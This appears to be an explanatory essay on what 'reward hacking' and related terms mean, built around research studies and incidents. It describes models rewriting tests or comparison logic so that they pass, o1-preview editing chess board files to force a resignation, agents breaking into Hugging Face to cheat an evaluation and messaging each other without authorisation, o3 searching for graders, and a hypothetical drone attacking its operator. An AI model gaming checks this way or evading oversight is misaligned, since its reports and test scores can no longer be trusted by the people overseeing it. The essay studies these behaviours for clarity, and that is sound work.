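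The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, as they had GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which often cheated before training, cheated less after it, but still more than if the instruction had stayed in the prompts. The researchers did not train on the answers with the reasoning removed, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation.

The experiment shows that grading final answers correctly does not guarantee an honest model. But it used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and the examples came from a prompt that asked for cheating. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model think more about gaming its tests could have a similar effect.

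### Cheating that the reward reinforced

Task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation often occur together. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL. In one cheat, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes, the model changed how its program's output was compared with other values, so that the output counted as equal to whatever the test expected and every test passed. This was task gaming because the model had not solved the problem in its prompt, and misspecified-reward exploitation because passing the tests earned the training reward.

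According to Rogero's summary of the study, learning to cheat at coding also drastically increased deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

A smaller experiment shows more exactly how a reward can reinforce cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files. One file held the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other held the test. A model given 2, 3 and 4 with a target of 20 could answer (2 + 3) × 4. It could also change the target to 9 and answer 2 + 3 + 4, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The training reward depended on whether the test passed, while the researchers privately checked each answer against the original puzzle.

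The researchers trained eight models on this reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated and, before RL, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including some cheats (about 1.2%). After this stage, the models still almost never cheated. During RL, however, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B had the same preparation but hardly cheated.

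For most of these models, then, neither the faulty reward nor the bad examples were enough on their own to produce cheating. The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through RL alone changed the target. Rewriting the test during training is also reward tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because the test produces the reward.

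### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If a training reward favours cheating, developers can fix the reward or make the tests harder to exploit. That would not have helped Azarbal and colleagues, whose grading was already correct. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests that developers may also need to change the model's dispositions, for instance by making it less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit failure.

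Changing a model's dispositions may not be enough to stop cheating when the reward is bad. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave models "character training", meant to instil rules or values, and then trained them with RL on coding tasks that they could cheat on. The character training did not prevent cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic found more successful than human feedback, leaves the faulty reward in place and changes the prompt. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so a model that exploits them is following instructions. Azarbal and colleagues did nearly the reverse. They encouraged cheating when they collected the answers and dropped the encouragement when they trained on them. In both cases, the prompt affected what the model learned, as did the answers that training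 reinforced. Rogero cautions that inoculation has known gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

### Does reasoning training cause it?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* looks for the cause in models that other developers had already trained. Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner, whose definition of gaming covers any evaluation function, note that "reward hacking" sometimes has the same breadth and sometimes means only exploitation during RL training. Their own experiments concern models after training, in eight settings:

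| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the service more often from a hostile customer than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a rival assistant, more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
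| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt describes as the highest-scoring |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that would earn high reward |

To test the effect of training, they compared four pairs of models whose weights are public. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by giving the first RL reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem in writing. The second model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. For example, a relative increase of 170% would raise a rate from 10% to 27%.

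The smallest increase was between two OLMo models, the first of which had already learned to imitate the reasoning of RL-trained models. Excluding that pair, the smallest increase was 56%. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings, which here include data entry, and by 43% in the other settings.

These comparisons are good evidence that something about reasoning training increases gaming, because the two models in each pair are otherwise so similar. They do not show that the training rewarded cheating. The researchers offer two possible explanations, which they could not distinguish without access to the training data. The models may have learned exploits that a faulty reward reinforced, which is METR's explanation for o3. Or the general style of reasoning that RL encourages may lead to gaming even when every reward is correct, which the perfect-labels experiment makes more credible.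 The large rise in gaming on coding tasks fits either explanation, since coding problems are common in this kind of training.

Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability. In complicated settings such as data entry, the models without reasoning training sometimes made too little progress to have a chance to cheat.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) favours the first explanation. It found that nearly every leading coding model it tested tried to cheat, even in an environment hardened against cheating, and attributes this to RL environments that leak the answer. But a finished model's cheating does not by itself show where the model learned to cheat. Çağatan and Zhao observed training directly by using RL on smaller models in their gridworlds. The observed reward rose, but performance on the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes fell. This supports the first explanation for those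 models, but it provides little evidence about commercial models, whose training is undisclosed.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested two remedies that don't require knowing the cause of the gaming. The first was to give the model the option not to complete an impossible task. In data entry, permission to skip the task cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%, but a similar option worked less well in coding. The second was to tell the model not to use the specific exploit being measured. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed anyway. It almost eliminated invalid sales but again had less effect in coding. Such precise instructions may work better than METR's general requests, but an ordinary user would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

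### One program in three situations

Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model writes a program that returns 20 for exactly those inputs and the correct answer for all others. This program passes every test, while a correct one would fail the faulty test.

In the first situation, the model is in RL training and receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In the second, a tester runs the same tests on a finished model and records the score. In the third, a user asks for a working program and tells the model not to cheat, and nobody scores the result.

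| Whose usage | In training | In an evaluation | For the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Reward hacking, also called specification gaming | Neither | Neither |
| The reply to Byrnes | Reward hacking and specification gaming | Specification gaming | Usually neither; borderline if the model fools the user |
| METR | Reward hacking | Reward hacking, with the footnote that there is no reward | Reward hacking, if any cheating on a task counts |
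| Skalse and colleagues | Reward hacking | Not reward hacking unless the score is treated as a reward | Not reward hacking |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Specification gaming | Specification gaming | Depends on whether the tests or the instructions are the specification |
| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | Specification gaming | Specification gaming | Specification gaming only if the tests count as an evaluation function |
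| *Confusion around the term reward hacking* | Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming | Task gaming | Task gaming |

The training case is easy to classify because the proxy and true rewards are both explicit. Switching from the honest program to the cheating one raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1. If the true reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other, the same switch lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, which is the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition.

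The user's case is the hardest to classify because either the tests or the instruction not to cheat could count as the specification. The program passes the tests but breaks the instruction. Someone who treats the tests as the specification will call this specification gaming, while Byrnes, who looks to the instruction, will call it disobedience.

In the last two situations, "task gaming" describes what the model did, regardless of how it was trained. The model may have learned to cheat from a faulty reward, from imitating another model's cheats, or from training that never rewarded cheating.

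## How news reports and debate mix the terms up

### Hacking as breaking into computers

The term "reward hacking" draws on the programmer's sense of "hack", which can mean any clever or improvised solution. Most people take hacking to mean breaking into a computer, and coverage of a 2025 chess experiment shows how easily that meaning replaces the programmer's.

Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* in February 2025. They told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. The models entered their moves by typing commands on a computer that also held the game's files. TIME (2025) reported that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and succeeded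 in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five did not try unless the researchers gave them hints.

In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned. Klein writes in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that models also ran a second copy of Stockfish to choose their moves, or replaced the copy they were playing against.

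Headlines treated this as bad character, though Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, did mention that Palisade had given the models the access they used. TIME wrote of models "hacking their opponent" and exploiting "cybersecurity loopholes". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Cheating Behavior in Chess Experiments* (2025), repeated the claim about hacking opponents and added "disabling oversight" and "lying", which match a separate experiment that TIME described later in the same article. Alfaro, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, took the story to imply a basic form of consciousness, which TIME had not suggested.

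Critics of the study objected that the models had not broken into anything. The models had access to the files, the standard prompt invited them to look around before playing, and nothing in it forbade changing the game. People also often edit game files for innocent reasons, as a programmer might when setting up a lost position to check that Stockfish resigns correctly. On this view, the models could reasonably have taken the task for a puzzle that happened to involve chess.

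A Palisade researcher replied that chess has well-known rules and that most of the models followed them when given the same instructions. The critics answered that the rules of chess don't settle whether the model's task is to play chess. They also argued that a vague enough instruction is better evidence about the person who gave it than about whoever follows it.

The prompt affected how often models cheated. Klein reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time when the prompt described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion". But the prompt cannot explain why models given the same prompt behaved so differently.

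The critics are right to object to "hacking", at least as newspaper readers understand the word. Their objection to "specification gaming", the term in Palisade's title, is weaker, because that term has never implied malice or a security breach. Both "specification gaming" and "task gaming" fit if Palisade wanted a legal game of chess. "Reward hacking" in the RL sense does not fit, because the models received no reward. Uuk and colleagues define reward hacking as an RL agent exploiting a misspecified reward, yet they classify the chess study as reward hacking, though they criticise the study's "questionable prompting" and "imprecise property definition".

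### When the break-in was real

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The word "hacked" was literally correct in these cases. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) distinguished the intrusion from its purpose in its headline, which stated that the models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation".

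A second Fortune article, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), called the behaviour reward hacking. It defined the term as scoring well, or producing the requested result, "by gaming the setup rather than doing the task honestly". This definition doesn't mention a training reward, so it describes task gaming. It covers the chess games and METR's tests of o3, but it fits the original boat race badly, because the boat collected points that the game openly offered. It also leaves out ChatGPT's goblins, which a faulty reward encouraged without any dishonesty.

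OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) defines reward hacking as doing a task in a way nobody intended to earn more reward, or to earn it with less effort. The definition fits OpenAI's historical example, the boat. Applied to the incident, it conflates two stages that OpenAI's own account separates. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed their environments for ways to cheat, and training reinforced the behaviour, which is reward hacking in the RL sense. The intrusion came later, in an evaluation. OpenAI writes that the earlier reinforcement "may have contributed" to it, which is the kind of explicit hypothesis about training that Byrnes had asked for.

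The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer through cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Looking up answers was therefore successful task gaming, while much of the work that followed was a failed attempt to satisfy an imagined check.

OpenAI discusses these events under the heading "Reward hacking and infrastructure tampering", which could lead readers to confuse infrastructure tampering with reward tampering. Infrastructure tampering is reward tampering only if it affects the process that produces the reward. The behaviour that increased in training consisted mainly of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting settings and testing the limits of tools. Reading a grader's code without changing it is not reward tampering.

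According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models were asked to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations, which they mostly believed were part of the exercise. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software set up around a model.

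None of the terms for gaming fits a model that does its assigned task against the wrong target. Anthropic's description is generous to Claude Opus 4.7, which continued its attack after recognising that the systems were real. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. That was a serious failure of judgement, but the model did not exploit a gap between a score and the intended task.

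Press reports blurred the difference between the companies. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan (2026) used "rogue" only for OpenAI's models. But in December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that agents at both companies "broke out of testing environments". Anthropic maintains that its models never deliberately tried to escape. By then, according to Bloomberg, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission had asked about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, so the case for a penalty does not depend on whether anyone calls the behaviour reward hacking.

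### High reward as a desire for reward

"Reward hacking" can also suggest that a system wants reward. Alex Turner, who later worked on the perfect-labels experiment, argued against this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a simple form of RL, training changes a network's weights w after an action a in situation s by

Δw = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

R is the reward and η (eta) is a small number that sets the step size. The last term is the direction in which changing the weights makes the action more likely. A large positive reward therefore strengthens whatever in the network produced the action. The formula doesn't require the network to represent R or aim at it. A network that steers the CoastRunners boat could learn to turn towards reappearing targets without containing anything that corresponds to points.

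Turner argues that training does not have to produce systems that aim at reward, which leaves open that some do. Everitt and colleagues' standard agent is designed to aim at reward. A language model might also learn to think about its reward if doing so led to actions that scored well.

Something like this seems to have happened with o3. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which examines part of o3's RL training before any safety training. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned about reward more often, and searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. In one test it considered which answers would "maximize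 final reward".

Some researchers concluded that o3 was only seeking reward on each task, which they found less worrying than a hidden long-term aim. They noted that it used crude exploits in toy tests, where a model protecting a secret goal would have had good reason to behave. Others replied that such a model might use the exploits anyway, because developers rarely retrain a model heavily over such a small offence. These critics also found o3's reasoning too convoluted to support either reading. OpenAI concluded that metagaming "may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental", meaning that the model might value reward for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

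That caution seems right. The study also found that while talk of reward increased, the rate of successful reward hacking across o3's training environments "remained very low". Motive and behaviour need separate names because a model can reason about reward without hacking it, or hack it without such reasoning, as the boat did.

In August, OpenAI blurred the distinction by describing metagaming as reasoning about training or evaluation "in order to maximize reward". The March definition included no such motive. "Reward seeking" is a better name for the hypothesis that a model aims at reward, and a high score alone is not enough evidence for that hypothesis.

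### A wrong goal learned from a correct reward

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Rohin Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In one example, an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. It trains alongside an expert that knows the order, and learns to follow the expert. When the researchers replace the expert with a partner that visits them in the wrong order, the agent follows that partner too and loses reward.

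The reward function was correct throughout. It penalised the wrong order, so the agent's behaviour scored badly under the reward function and was also bad by the designer's standard. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires that some change of policy raise the proxy return and lower the true return. This is impossible when the proxy is the true reward, because the two returns are always equal. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, because misgeneralisation "could occur even if the specification is correct".

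Researchers do not always observe this distinction. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* has "reward hacker" in its title, although the model learned to cheat from training on honest answers and received no RL reward. This is closer to misgeneralisation, since the model picked up a bad habit from correct answers. It is not a textbook case, because the training examples openly showed the unwanted reasoning about tests. Uuk and colleagues also had trouble finding clear evidence of goal misgeneralisation in language models. They assessed one study and doubted that it measured the right thing.

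The Hugging Face incident contains another possible case. Nolan applied the term "reward hacking" to the episode the day after OpenAI disclosed it. A month later, OpenAI listed reward hacking as one of four contributing patterns. Another was unauthorised communication, in which agents meant to work alone left messages for one another. OpenAI believes this began as "generalization from multi-agent training", in which agents are allowed to cooperate. If the rewards in that training were correct, the agents had learned a useful habit and then used it where it was not allowed. But severe forms of the behaviour became more common during a training run, so a reward may later have reinforced it.

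Mislabelling such cases points developers to the wrong repair, such as improving the reward function of Shah's agent. That agent needed training with unreliable partners, so that following a partner and visiting the spheres in order would earn different rewards.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone assigned to find and destroy missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike. Hamilton said the drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. After its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

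The society published the story in a summary of the conference, and news outlets around the world reported it as a real test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military and the Air Force had never run it, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

If the story had been true, the terms would have applied as follows.

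| Term | Would it fit? |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes. The points rewarded destroyed sites and ignored the operator's authority |
| Reward hacking in the RL sense | Yes, if the points were the training reward |
| Reward tampering | Only if the operator's decisions helped to determine the reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No, because the scoring rule was itself wrong |
| Task gaming | Not in the strict sense, since the drone learned its task from points and not from a prompt |

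Tampering is the hardest of these to judge. If a veto only prevented a strike, the drone removed an obstacle and did not interfere with its reward process. If a veto also cancelled the points for a forbidden strike, destroying the tower cut off feedback to the reward function. That would resemble the gridworld agent that avoids the user who might correct its settings.

As a thought experiment, the story illustrates how a badly chosen reward could favour a terrible action, and how penalising one such action can fail to rule out another. It is not evidence that any system has found such an action in training.

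### Rates that count different things

In November 2026, Sumer Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, a study in which 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

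The figures do not show that Vaid's agents were worse than every model in the tracker. Gray Swan's figure is a share of runs across a fixed set of scenarios, while Vaid's is a share of agents in an experiment on whether cheating spreads, and those agents were selected for low rates when working alone. Gray Swan counts "cheating" and Vaid's title uses "reward hacking", but using the same term for both would not make the figures comparable, because the agents faced different tasks under different conditions.

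Even within one study, the rate depends on whether it counts attempts or only successes. In the chess experiment, o1-preview's rate was 37% for attempts and 6% for successes, while DeepSeek R1's was 11% for attempts and zero for successes. TIME adds that preliminary tests had found higher rates for o1-preview. Palisade excluded those results because the rates later fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards. A figure for a commercial model may therefore hold only for the weeks when it was measured.

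Findings about o3 are especially easy to misread as contradictory. METR found that the model cheated often on some tasks, while OpenAI found very little successful reward hacking during part of its training. Both findings can be true because METR tested the finished model on a task that left room for cheating, while OpenAI averaged over many training environments at an earlier stage and counted only the exploits that worked.
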